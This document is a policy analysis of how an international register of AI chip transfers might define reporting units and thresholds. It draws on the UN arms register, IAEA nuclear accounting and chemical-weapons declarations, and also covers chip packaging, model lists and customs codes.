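# Reporting units and thresholds for an international register of AI accelerator transfers

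## What a register of AI chip transfers would record

An international register of AI chip transfers would record each year which countries sent AI chips abroad and which received them, based on governments' own declarations. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI systems, together with its memory. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Researchers have proposed registers of such chips since at least 2023, but as of December 2026 none has become a working international register.

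The obvious model is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991 to promote transparency in armaments. Each year, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) invites every member state to report its arms exports and imports from the previous calendar year by 31 May. The request covers small arms and seven categories of heavy weapon, from battle tanks to missiles. States may also provide background information on their military holdings and purchases from domestic manufacturers. Reporting is voluntary. UNODA counts 175 states that have reported at least once, though this doesn't show how many report every year. It estimates that the register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

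That estimate is encouraging for chips, because their supply is even more concentrated. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the views of independent scientists, not the UN. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US registration rule in 2024, estimated that Nvidia and AMD together hold more than 95 percent of the market for high-end chips. Reports from a handful of exporting governments could therefore cover most of the trade, even if many importers did not report.

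At its simplest, a chip return would contain entries such as "State A exported 20,000 H100s to State B in 2027". The two governments must agree on what they are counting before their entries can match.

### Chips, servers, racks and clusters

Accelerators often cross borders inside larger machines. Manufacturers mount several of them in a server, a computer with its own ordinary processors, memory and network ports; a common H100 server holds eight. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers and supplies power and often cooling, and in some newer Nvidia designs the whole rack works as one machine with 72 accelerators. A data center is the building or campus that houses the racks. If State A's customs office counts servers and State B's counts accelerators, the same shipment of eight-accelerator servers would appear as 2,500 items in State A's return and 20,000 in State B's. Anyone comparing the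 two would suspect that part of the shipment had gone missing.

A cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one task, regardless of which cabinets or buildings house them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) applies the word to any amount of compute (computing power) that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. In practice the parts usually sit together, because communication over distance is less efficient. One data center can hold several clusters, and an operator can rewire them after the chips arrive. An exporter's shipping papers can therefore show the number of chips and servers, but only the operator knows how they are clustered.

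Many graphics processors would fall outside the register. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on checking compliance with rules about AI training, Shavit (2023) counts Google's TPUs, Nvidia's A100 and H100, and AMD's MI250 as specialized chips, but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, which goes into gaming computers. He distinguishes them by how fast the chips exchange data with one another, because a large training run needs hundreds or thousands of them working in step.

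### Operations and number formats

Engineers measure a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. A report of a chip transfer can state the chip's FLOP/s but not the total FLOP it will perform, because that depends on how long and how hard its owner runs it.

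The rate depends on the number format, or precision, which is how many bits store each number. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 values, and eight bits at most 256. Shorter formats are less exact, but a chip can process more numbers per second in them.

A chip like the H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If State A exports 1,000 of these chips and declares their 16-bit rate, while State C exports 1,000 identical chips and declares their 8-bit rate, State C will appear to have shipped twice as much computing power, even though both declarations are accurate. A form that collects FLOP/s therefore has to specify the number format or use a measure that corrects for it. The US export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), corrects for the format by multiplying the rate by the bit length.

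### The proposals so far

Shavit proposes a chip-owner directory to help governments check that nobody has used a large number of chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips, and they need a complete list to draw the sample. An international consortium of governments would maintain the directory, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency runs nuclear inspections for its members. The consortium would track the silicon from the factory through packaging to the buyer, and the last holder would be responsible for any batch that vanished on the way. The directory would link each chip's unique ID to its final owner, and entries would change when owners resold or broke their chips. It could leave out small purchases by individuals.

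Shavit concedes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments may be unable to find some of them. Those untracked chips limit how small a training run his system could detect. A register of transfers would have the same gap at launch unless states also declared the chips they already held.

Sastry and colleagues sketch an international AI chip registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. Each chip would carry a physical identifier from the factory, though they don't settle how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. The registry is one of many illustrative options in the paper, and its 19 authors disagree about which are desirable. Before anyone sets up the registry, they want to know what an oppressive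 government could do with its records and whether small consumers could be exempt.

*OHGOOD*, a May 2024 LessWrong post by Adam Jones (listed on GreaterWrong's *Compute governance* page), proposes a third design, in which an international non-profit would keep the register. The buyer would have to confirm each sale, because a seller could otherwise claim to have sold chips it still held. The non-profit would also record rentals, losses and destroyed chips.

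Later papers differ on who would run the registry and who would report to it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), manufacturers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body, and the first step would be to define which chips qualify. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the United States and its allies would keep the registry to stop chips from reaching countries and customers that should not have them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists a chip registry among proposed mechanisms and compares it with the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for fissile material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the most optimistic assessment of feasibility, rating a registry of chip owners and locations as achievable in under a year.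 That rating covers the technical and administrative work, not whether rival governments would sign up.

In nearly all of these designs, companies report to a registry that tracks each chip as it changes hands. Under the UN arms register, governments instead report annual totals. Reporting this way would reveal less and cost less, but it requires governments to know what their companies have shipped.

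National law may soon supply some of that knowledge. Under the Chip Security Act, a US bill, companies that make advanced AI chips would have to keep track of where their products are and alert officials to any that seemed to have reached banned buyers (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). In early December 2026, unnamed sources told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense package, which still had to pass. The version that a House committee approved in March lists periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination as only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Even a strict version would inform only the US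 government. Governments have also begun to coordinate. In November, officials of ten states, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on unauthorized transfer and misuse of AI technology (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

For now, anyone who wants to know where the chips are depends on outside estimates. In April 2026, the research organization Epoch AI launched a public dataset that, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers the largest US cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers. Epoch AI draws on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports, and says it attributes ownership informally, without strict legal criteria. The dataset is useful, but no government has vouched for its numbers.

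### What the register would be for

Convergence Analysis expects a registration policy to reduce smuggling, give a clearer view of who holds large amounts of compute, and lay the groundwork for later limits on it. Each of these benefits calls for a different reporting unit, which makes it hard to get all three from one form.

UNODA describes the arms register as a way to build confidence and give early warning of military build-ups. A chip register with a similar purpose would help a government tell whether a rival is amassing computing power. Device counts are a poor measure of this, because two states could each import 100,000 accelerators while one state's were four times as fast. The government would need total performance, in TPP, FLOP/s or H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would perform the same).

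Large-scale smuggling is undermining US export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. To trace smuggled chips, the exporter and the importer have to count the same physical items, by model and ideally by serial number. If they reported only total performance, a dealer could replace 500 fast chips in a consignment with 2,000 chips a quarter as fast, and the total on arrival would still match the total on departure.

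A limit on compute would require different information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, and divides verification into confirming that declared uses follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. For that, inspectors need to know how much performance is located in one place or one network. National totals are of little help because a million accelerators spread among universities and hospitals pose a different problem from a million in one cluster.

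*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* pairs its chip registry with a registry of data centers, and suggests listing those with more than one megawatt of electrical power, or about 1,000 H100s. An inspector can measure power without knowing which chips are inside.

If the aim is a limit, transfers are also the wrong thing to record, or at least not enough. Chips that a country makes and installs at home never cross a border, and exported chips may serve customers elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to evade any check that relies on tracing shipments. Most frontier developers already use chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI. A register could therefore record every delivery correctly without showing who was training which models.

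The needs for an overview and for tracing conflict less than they seem to. Given the model and number of devices, anyone with the manufacturer's specifications can calculate total performance in any format, and roughly estimate the power draw, but no one can work out the number of devices from a total. A drafter who wants to meet both needs therefore has a reason to collect the model and number of devices and let readers calculate the totals, though a government may object to disclosing that much detail about its purchases.

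### Two kinds of threshold

No government will want to declare every graphics card. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting any tracking to specific chips or to certain volumes of chips, so a drafter can use two kinds of threshold. A chip threshold sets the performance at which a type of chip becomes reportable. A quantity threshold sets the amount, in one shipment, in a year or at one site, at which reporting begins.

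A state can import a million chips that fall just short of the chip threshold and declare nothing. If the quantity threshold is 1,000 chips per shipment, an importer can avoid reporting by ordering 999 at a time. Sastry and colleagues cite a US tax form that addresses this kind of splitting. Businesses must use it to report cash receipts above $10,000, whether the money arrives in one transaction or in two or more related ones.

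The United States has recently considered quantity thresholds in two different units. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes a draft rule of March 2026 that counted devices, with steps at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, in which UA.News relays a TechCrunch report, describes a rule the administration was preparing in November that counted performance, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. An importer who moved to chips twice as fast could double its computing power without reaching a higher step under the March draft, but would reach the November threshold with half as many chips.

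A drafter needs to settle these points in order, starting with the register's purpose, because it determines which unit matters most. The next step is to define the item being counted, since "1,000 units" means 1,000 accelerators if an exporter counts them individually but 8,000 if it counts eight-chip servers. A chip threshold then needs an agreed measure of performance, and a quantity threshold depends on all of these decisions, including which chips count toward it. The layout of the return and the checks on it can wait until the drafter has decided what its numbers represent.

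## How the UN arms register sets its thresholds, and what carries over to chips

Governments have reported arms transfers to the UN register since 1993, using definitions that fit on two pages. Drafters of a chip register can learn from the UN register how diplomats set numerical thresholds for large weapons and how well those thresholds have lasted. The table below is based on United Nations (2016), a report by experts from 15 governments who reviewed the register that year.

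| Category | What makes an item reportable |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a main gun of at least 75 mm caliber |
| Armored combat vehicles | Carries a squad of four or more infantry, or has a weapon of at least 12.5 mm caliber or a missile launcher |
| Large-caliber artillery | Has a caliber of at least 75 mm and fires mainly by indirect fire |
| Combat aircraft, crewed or uncrewed | Designed, equipped or modified to attack targets |
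| Attack helicopters | Designed, equipped or modified to attack targets, with a built-in aiming system |
| Warships | Displaces at least 500 tonnes, or displaces less and can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km |
| Missiles and launchers | Range of at least 25 km, leaving out ground-to-air missiles; portable air-defense systems count separately |

Caliber is the width of the barrel, and displacement is in effect the weight of the ship. According to UNODA (2022), a later expert group recommended adding uncrewed combat aircraft with rotors to the helicopter category, which now covers them.

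A tank has to meet both the weight and the gun condition, but a vehicle that fails one of them often qualifies for another category. A 30-tonne armored vehicle with a 30 mm gun is not a tank, for example, but it counts as an armored combat vehicle because a 12.5 mm weapon is enough for that category. The Dutch foreign ministry's return for 2021, *Report of international conventional arms transfers*, lists four Leopard 1s as battle tanks and 15 other vehicles of the Leopard 1 family, including six bridge layers and a recovery vehicle, as armored combat vehicles.

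Under the warship rule, a ship armed for military use is reportable if it displaces at least 500 tonnes, whatever weapons it carries, or if it is smaller but can launch missiles or torpedoes at least 25 km. A 3,000-tonne frigate is therefore reportable, as is a 300-tonne boat with 100 km anti-ship missiles, but a 300-tonne patrol boat with a machine gun is not. A threshold based only on size would let a navy buy a fleet of small missile boats without reporting them, while one based only on weapons would miss ships like the six mine hunters that the Netherlands lists among its warships, which presumably qualify by size. US export rules for chips have a similar either-or form, with total performance in place of tonnage and performance per unit of chip area in place of missile range.

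The register sets no numerical threshold for aircraft, so governments have to judge what an aircraft is for. In its return for 2023, the United States listed five P-8 maritime patrol planes as combat aircraft and 31 UH-60M Black Hawks as attack helicopters, though Black Hawks are better known as transport helicopters. Another government might have left the Black Hawks out.

### One line of a return

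The standard form has one line for each transfer. A government fills in the category, the other state, the number of items, the state of origin if that is not the exporter, and any intermediate location. Two optional columns are for a description of the item and comments on the transfer.

The four lines below come from the Dutch return and the American one, the US Mission to the OSCE's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025), which the United States sent to other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). None shows an intermediate location.

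| Return | Category | Other state | Items | Other state of origin | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exports, 2023 | Battle tanks | Poland | 30 | None | M1A1 |
| US exports, 2023 | Missiles and launchers | Poland | 18 | None | M31 MLRS rocket pod |
| Dutch exports, 2021 | Battle tanks | Germany | 4 | Germany | Leopard 1 |
| Dutch imports, 2021 | Light machine guns | Belgium | Not declared | None | FN MAG |

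The M1A1 line names the model, so a reader can look up the tank's weight, gun and age. Other lines are vaguer. The United States reported sending 158 "Armored Vehicles" to Ukraine and 66 "Tactical Vehicles" to Belgium, and it did not have to be more specific because the description is optional.

The rocket pods show how loosely a government can use the word "item". Each M31 pod holds six rockets, so the 18 pods sent to Poland contained 108. In the same category, the United States reported 36 launchers and 60 missiles for Kuwait, a total of 96 items that mixes two kinds of equipment. Under the notes to the form, a launcher for a portable air-defense system counts even without a missile, but a missile without a launcher doesn't. The notes have no such rule for rockets in pods.

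The origin column is also unreliable. The United States listed no other state of origin for the five T-72 tanks and four Mi-17 helicopters it sent to Ukraine, although both are Soviet designs. Origin would be even harder to record for chips. A US company may design an accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a third company builds into a server elsewhere, and any of the three places could be considered the origin. If a chip register kept the column, its drafters would have to specify which step determines origin.

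Governments also withhold some figures. The Netherlands marked the number "not declared" on all eight of its lines for imported light machine guns, and gave only a national total for its missile holdings (449), citing security regulations. Governments would probably be just as reluctant to report chip purchases by their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Dutch return is still useful, because marking a number as withheld at least shows that a transfer took place.

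### Why it works to count tanks

Counting items suits tanks because each tank is a usable weapon. Tanks need crews and fuel and fight better together, but an army that buys 30 has 30 machines that can each move and fire. The count can occasionally mislead. For example, the Netherlands reported sending one F-16 to Belgium and noted that it was non-operational, but the form lists it as one item, just like a working aircraft.

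Weight and caliber also change slowly. The Leopard 1, which entered service in 1965, weighs around 40 tonnes and has a 105 mm gun. The M1A1, which is two decades younger, weighs well over 50 tonnes and has a 120 mm gun. Both are so far above the register's thresholds of 16.5 tonnes and 75 mm that nobody has to revise them when a new tank appears.

When governments have changed a threshold, they have done so to include smaller weapons. In 2003 an expert group recommended lowering the artillery threshold from 100 mm to 75 mm, which is why the United States now reports 81 mm mortars, including 45 for Ukraine in 2023. The warship threshold fell from 750 to 500 tonnes after a 2006 review. Progress in weapons had not made the old threshold meaningless in either case.

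Chips fall far short of this second condition. According to Nvidia's specifications, peak performance in 16-bit operations per second rose from about 312 trillion for the A100 of 2020 to about 1,000 trillion for the H100 of 2022 and 2,500 trillion for the B200 of 2024. An import of 10,000 of the newest chips therefore meant about eight times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2020.

A fixed chip threshold would become outdated just as fast. Suppose a drafter in 2020 had set it at 300 trillion operations a second, to cover the A100 and leave out gaming cards. Two years later Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a gaming card that reaches about 330 trillion. The threshold would have begun to cover gaming cards, and every later generation would have brought in more of them.

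Whether chips meet the first condition depends on what the buyer does with them. A single H100 can run a small model for a few users, so it is usable alone, as a tank is. Training a leading model takes thousands of H100s, and the largest models are too big to run on a single chip. One H100 makes no difference to a rival government, but 50,000 in one network might matter a great deal.

A defender of counting could reply that weapons in the same category differ too. The Netherlands counted both 59 F-16s and 22 F-35As as combat aircraft, and readers can interpret those counts because they know the models. Knowing the model makes chip counts interpretable in the same way. Chips are also easier to convert, since there is no formula for how many F-16s equal an F-35A, but anyone can calculate that about 3,200 A100s have the same peak 16-bit rate as 1,000 H100s. That comparison leaves out memory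 and networking, so it is only a first approximation.

The arms register has no quantity threshold, so the United States reported even a single armored vehicle for the Solomon Islands. Reporting every item is manageable when the numbers are small. The whole American stock of battle tanks in the 2023 return is 4,114. Chip orders can be far larger, and universities and small companies also buy chips a few at a time, so a chip register needs a quantity threshold.

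### Measuring by weight: nuclear material and chemicals

Governments already have systems for declaring goods that matter only in bulk, and those systems use weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and the significant quantity is 25 kg of it in highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) and 75 kg in uranium below that level.

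The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections, not as a reporting threshold. It designs its checks to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a set time, but states have to account for much smaller amounts. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, for example, a state gives notice before it exports more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. Shipments to the same country within three months count together, so exporters can't avoid giving notice by splitting a shipment.

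The effective kilogram is the part of this system that most resembles a measure for chips. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the state multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment:

effective kilograms = weight in kg × (enrichment)²

100 kg of uranium at 5 percent enrichment is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms, and 100 kg at 20 percent is 4 effective kilograms. The formula puts material of different quality on one scale, so a single threshold can apply to all of it. An H100-equivalent does the same for chips. Governments agreed on the weighting as a convention, and nobody claims that it measures danger exactly, so the lack of a perfect chip measure should not worry drafters.

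A significant quantity for computing power would be harder to define. It would have to be enough to do something that governments have agreed is a concern, such as training a model of a given ability within three months, and they have not agreed on any such task. Even if they did, the figure would keep changing, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls as researchers find more efficient methods. The amount of plutonium in a bomb, by contrast, depends mostly on physics, and the IAEA has kept its figure for decades.

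The Chemical Weapons Convention sets annual weight thresholds for chemical plants. Its members must declare a plant site if a plant there has produced, processed or consumed more than a set amount of a listed chemical in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next. The threshold is 1 kg for BZ, an incapacitating agent; 100 kg for Amiton, a nerve agent that began as a pesticide; and 1 tonne for chemicals such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks and dyes. For chemicals that industry makes in large volumes, such as phosgene, only production counts, and the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

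The Chemical Weapons Convention sets higher thresholds for routine inspections than for declarations. Inspections begin at ten times the declaration level for the first three groups, and at 200 tonnes for phosgene and similar chemicals. Declaring a site takes little effort, while inspecting it takes a lot, so the convention requires declarations from many sites and opens fewer of them to inspectors. A chip register could set separate levels for declaration and inspection for the same reason.

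Members of the convention also declare national totals each year for the more dangerous of these industrial chemicals, including imports from and exports to each country. These declarations are a closer precedent for a chip return than the arms register because they cover goods that private companies make for mostly peaceful purposes, measure amounts, and are legally required.

### Are chips more like weapons or like material?

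In most ways that matter for arms control, chips resemble material more than weapons. Their performance adds up, at least roughly, so a buyer can replace one model with a larger number of weaker ones. They also come in grades. Nearly all of them do ordinary commercial work, and they become a concern only when someone gathers a great many. A register that treated each chip as a weapon would alarm readers about harmless purchases, while a simple count of chips would give them little information about the worrying ones.

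Chips are easier to keep track of than plutonium. Plutonium at a reprocessing plant passes through pipes and tanks as a liquid, and inspectors measure it with instruments that have some error, so a small loss can go undetected. Inspectors can count 5,000 H100s in a warehouse exactly, and each chip can carry its own serial number. Owners also cannot refine slow chips into fast ones, as an enrichment plant does with uranium. They can link more slow chips together, but they lose some performance in doing so.

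A chip register would also need some way to remove old chips from its totals. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so a kilogram declared in 1980 is still a kilogram for practical purposes, and a tank can serve for half a century. But chips fail, and newer ones soon make them expensive to run by comparison. If a register added up every transfer since it began, the gap between its totals and the computing power actually in use would grow each year.

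The best nuclear comparison is with reactor fuel. Most power reactors receive fuel in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed rods. Each assembly has an identifying number, and the operator's records state how much uranium it contained when new. At these reactors, IAEA inspectors count and identify the assemblies, much as one would count tanks, and the agency uses the weights in the records. Chips could be handled the same way, with governments counting them by model and the register's staff converting the counts into performance.

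A fuel assembly contains the same uranium wherever it is sent, but a chip's usefulness depends partly on the network connecting it to other chips, which a national total leaves out. Chemical declarations avoid some of this problem because they cover named plant sites as well as the country. A register that recorded only transfers between states would lack this site information.

### What to copy from the arms register

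Publishing definitions is the easiest part of the UN register for a chip register to copy. Any government can look up what counts as a battle tank, and the definitions are attached to the returns. But national officials may copy the definitions into their own rules and never update them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 7 to Part 742*, part of the US export rules, describes warships in almost the same words as the register but still uses 750 tonnes, a figure the register has dropped. A 600-tonne patrol ship without long-range missiles or torpedoes therefore counts as a warship under the UN register but not under that US rule. If chip thresholds had to change every few years, such mismatches would become more common. It would be safer for national rules to refer to the register's current list than to copy the numbers.

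Annual totals by partner country also carry over to chips, as do reports from both exporter and importer, which can be checked against each other. The arms register weakens that check by letting each government decide when a transfer takes place. The Netherlands counts a weapon when it leaves the exporter's territory, while the United States counts it when title and control pass. A shipment that left in December and changed owners in January could therefore appear under different years even if both governments reported accurately. Chip shipments are large and frequent enough that a chip register should use one definition of when a transfer takes place.

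A chip register should also have a nil return, because without one nobody can tell a state with nothing to report from one that ignored the request. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), its yearly request to governments, asks states that traded no major weapons to say so, and lets those that plan no trade file one nil report that stays valid for three years. Participation is still low, with only 75 of the 193 UN members reporting in 2025 and 71 in 2024. Large exporters' reports can make up for missing ones in the totals, but a chip register would still lack importers' returns for many of the shipments that someone might want to check.

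A chip register should require the information that is optional on the UN form, namely the model and the background figures on holdings and domestic purchases. The United States already volunteers those figures for arms. It reported 64 combat aircraft bought from its own production in 2023 and 3,612 in service.

A chip register should avoid the arms register's slow pace of revision. Expert groups had discussed small arms since 2000, but in 2016 they recommended only a trial in which states reported them alongside the seven categories. UNODA's request for 2026 still describes small arms as the "plus one". The 2016 group also suggested that states mention uncrewed helicopters in the comments column, and another group recommended reporting them properly only six years later. Proposals to expand the register also face opposition. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told a General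 Assembly committee that it was skeptical of such attempts, recalling that some had used the register for purposes outside its scope, including to define arms embargoes.

States would press that objection harder over chips, because the United States already restricts chip exports and some importers would suspect that the register existed to enforce the restrictions. If every new threshold needed the consent of such states, an old one could still be in force three chip generations after it was agreed. Governments could instead agree once on the measure and on a procedure for updating the threshold, and leave the yearly figure to a technical body. The formula for effective kilograms shows that states will accept a weighting rule in advance, though they accepted it for a material whose properties were not about to change.

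## Deciding what counts as one item

Even if governments agree on how to update thresholds, they must also agree on what to count, because an AI chip takes several forms between the factory and the data center. It starts as a die, a rectangle of silicon that a manufacturer such as TSMC cuts from a wafer. A packaging plant mounts one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. The result is a packaged chip. Mounted on a circuit board, the chip becomes an accelerator module. Modules go into servers, which go into racks.

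Everyday language blurs these stages. Epoch AI points out that people use "chip" for both the die and the packaged device. "GPU" (graphics processing unit), the usual name for Nvidia's accelerators, is also ambiguous. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, a customs dispute over an Nvidia board, the US trade judge Wang (2026) had to define the word in a footnote because both sides used it for the processor and also for the whole board.

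### Counting one rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 18 trays, each in effect a server. A tray holds two modules, each with one CPU and two GPUs. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, lists 72 GPU packages for the whole rack, with two logic dies in each. The table's last column shows how many racks an importer could buy before having to report, if reporting began at 1,000 items.

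| What the form counts | Items in one GB200 NVL72 | Racks needed to reach 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1 | 1,000 |
| Servers (trays) | 18 | 56 |
| Accelerator modules | 36 | 28 |
| Packaged chips (GPUs) | 72 | 14 |
| Logic dies | 144 | 7 |

An importer of ten racks could truthfully report 10 items or 1,440, depending on what it counted as an item. If the register counted racks and set the threshold at 1,000, the importer could buy 999 racks, containing almost 72,000 GPUs, and report nothing.

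Nvidia itself has counted both packages and dies. The "72" in the rack's name is the number of packages. In 2025 the company announced the next generation as the Vera Rubin NVL144 because it planned to count dies from then on, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. The rack would still hold the same number of packages. Less than a year later, in January 2026, Nvidia launched it as the Vera Rubin NVL72, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) shows. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) suggests that counting dies had been too big a break with the earlier names.

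The rack was not due to ship until the second half of 2026, so the confusion had little practical effect. Still, a customs officer who compared a 2025 brochure with a 2026 invoice might conclude that half the chips were missing. Halving every die count would not fix this, because the number of logic dies per GPU varies. An H100 has one, a Blackwell GPU (the kind in the GB200) has two, and Glenn K. Lockwood lists four for the Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia announced for 2027.

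### Why the packaged chip is the best item

Dies also differ in size and purpose. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, by Epoch AI's figures, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Some dies do no arithmetic. The original Ascend 910 of 2019 contained one compute die, one die for input and output, four memory stacks and two pieces that only kept the package stable, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. An exporter could count that package as one, two or eight items.

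Servers and racks vary even more. A GB200 tray holds half as many accelerators as a common H100 server. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 accelerators across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, 2025). Nvidia increasingly treats large systems as its basic product, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes the company's unit of compute as no longer a GPU or even a server. But a register has to cover many makers whose racks have little in common.

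A form could therefore define one item as one package that contains at least one logic die, however many dies are inside and whatever machine it sits in. A GB200 module would be two items. The wafer-sized processor made by the US company Cerebras would be one item, although it has more than 50 times the area of an H100's die. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* concerns an accelerator box imported without its two processors or its memory. That box would count as zero items.

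### The case for and against counting devices

Companies already have the records needed to count packaged chips. An invoice for 500 servers names the server model, and the maker's specifications show eight accelerators in each, so a clerk can report 4,000 by simple multiplication. A government with no chip experts could fill in such a return, and an auditor could check it against the delivery notes and by walking through the data center.

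Serial numbers make the count much easier to check. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have a serial number on the board, and their software can display it. A government could keep a list of the serial numbers it counted and publish only the total. If State A reported sending 20,000 H100s and State B reported receiving 19,200, officials could compare the two lists and identify the 800 chips in dispute. The lists would also prevent double counting, because a chip that goes from State A to State B and then to State C keeps the same number.

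One serial number may cover a board with two GPUs, so the form needs a field for how many accelerators each number covers. In a liquid-cooled rack, the chips are under metal plates, so an inspector has to read the serial numbers through software or trust the label on the tray, which a dealer can replace.

The bigger problem is that a count doesn't reflect how fast the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, about four times as many. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, a lead of about 26 to one. Counts of national stocks have the same problem. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the US stock at 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China's at 4.6 million, and adds that the gap in computing power is larger than this threefold lead.

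The simplest remedy is to list each model on its own line, such as "20,000 H100s" and "5,000 B200s", so that readers can work out the total performance.

### A public list of models

Model names only help if they are specific enough to distinguish versions. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same compute die. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT has 144 GB at 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI also assumes a 96 GB version of the 950DT in its estimates. A return that listed "50,000 Ascend 950s" would not show which version the buyer had.

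A chip's performance can also change while its name stays the same. The board in the Atlas Power case was Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining product whose processor belongs to the same family as the A100's. The boards did not run at the speed the importer expected, so Nvidia supplied new firmware (the board's built-in software) by download. The importer installed it on each board, which changed the boards' performance after they had cleared customs.

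A register would therefore need a public list with a separate entry for each version of a chip. Each entry would give the designer, the product name and any earlier names, the number of logic dies, the amount of memory, and the highest performance the hardware can reach with any firmware the maker supplies. The list could also cover servers and racks, with the number of accelerators in each, so a clerk who found "NVL144" on one document and "NVL72" on another would know they were the same machine.

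The company that designed a chip is the obvious one to write its entry because it knows the specifications, but it has a reason to understate the performance of a chip that is close to the reporting threshold. US officials recently acted on a similar worry. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) described in November a rule under which chip factories can no longer assume that a design performs as their customer claims. The register's technical staff could likewise ask designers for evidence and test samples when in doubt. If a designer refused to take part, the staff could write the entry from published specifications and the findings of laboratories that take chips apart.

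Custom chips need a rule because some of them never reach the open market. Google designs its TPUs and keeps many of them in its own data centers, both for its own use and to rent to customers. When Google moves TPUs between its sites in different countries, there may be no sale and no ordinary invoice. Designers should therefore have to list a chip before its first export, whether or not they sell it. A company that wanted to protect an unreleased design could list it under a code name with approximate figures, then give exact ones at launch.

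Governments would sometimes need to report a chip that was not yet on the list. They could report it as "unlisted", with the designer's name and the number of logic dies, and the register's staff could fill in the model later. Without this option, an exporter might delay an entry to keep a new chip out of that year's returns.

### What customs data can supply

Customs offices already record most of what a return needs, including the date, partner country, quantity, weight and value of each shipment, but they have no reliable way to pick out AI chips. They sort goods with the Harmonized System, a set of product codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly every trading country. An accelerator can be classified under several of these codes, depending on its form.

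| Form | Code | What else travels under it |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers of all kinds, including those for phones and cars |
| Board or module | 8473.30 | Other computer parts and accessories |
| Server, tray or rack | 8471.50, though some officials and analysts use 8471.80 or 8471.90 | Ordinary servers and some motherboards |

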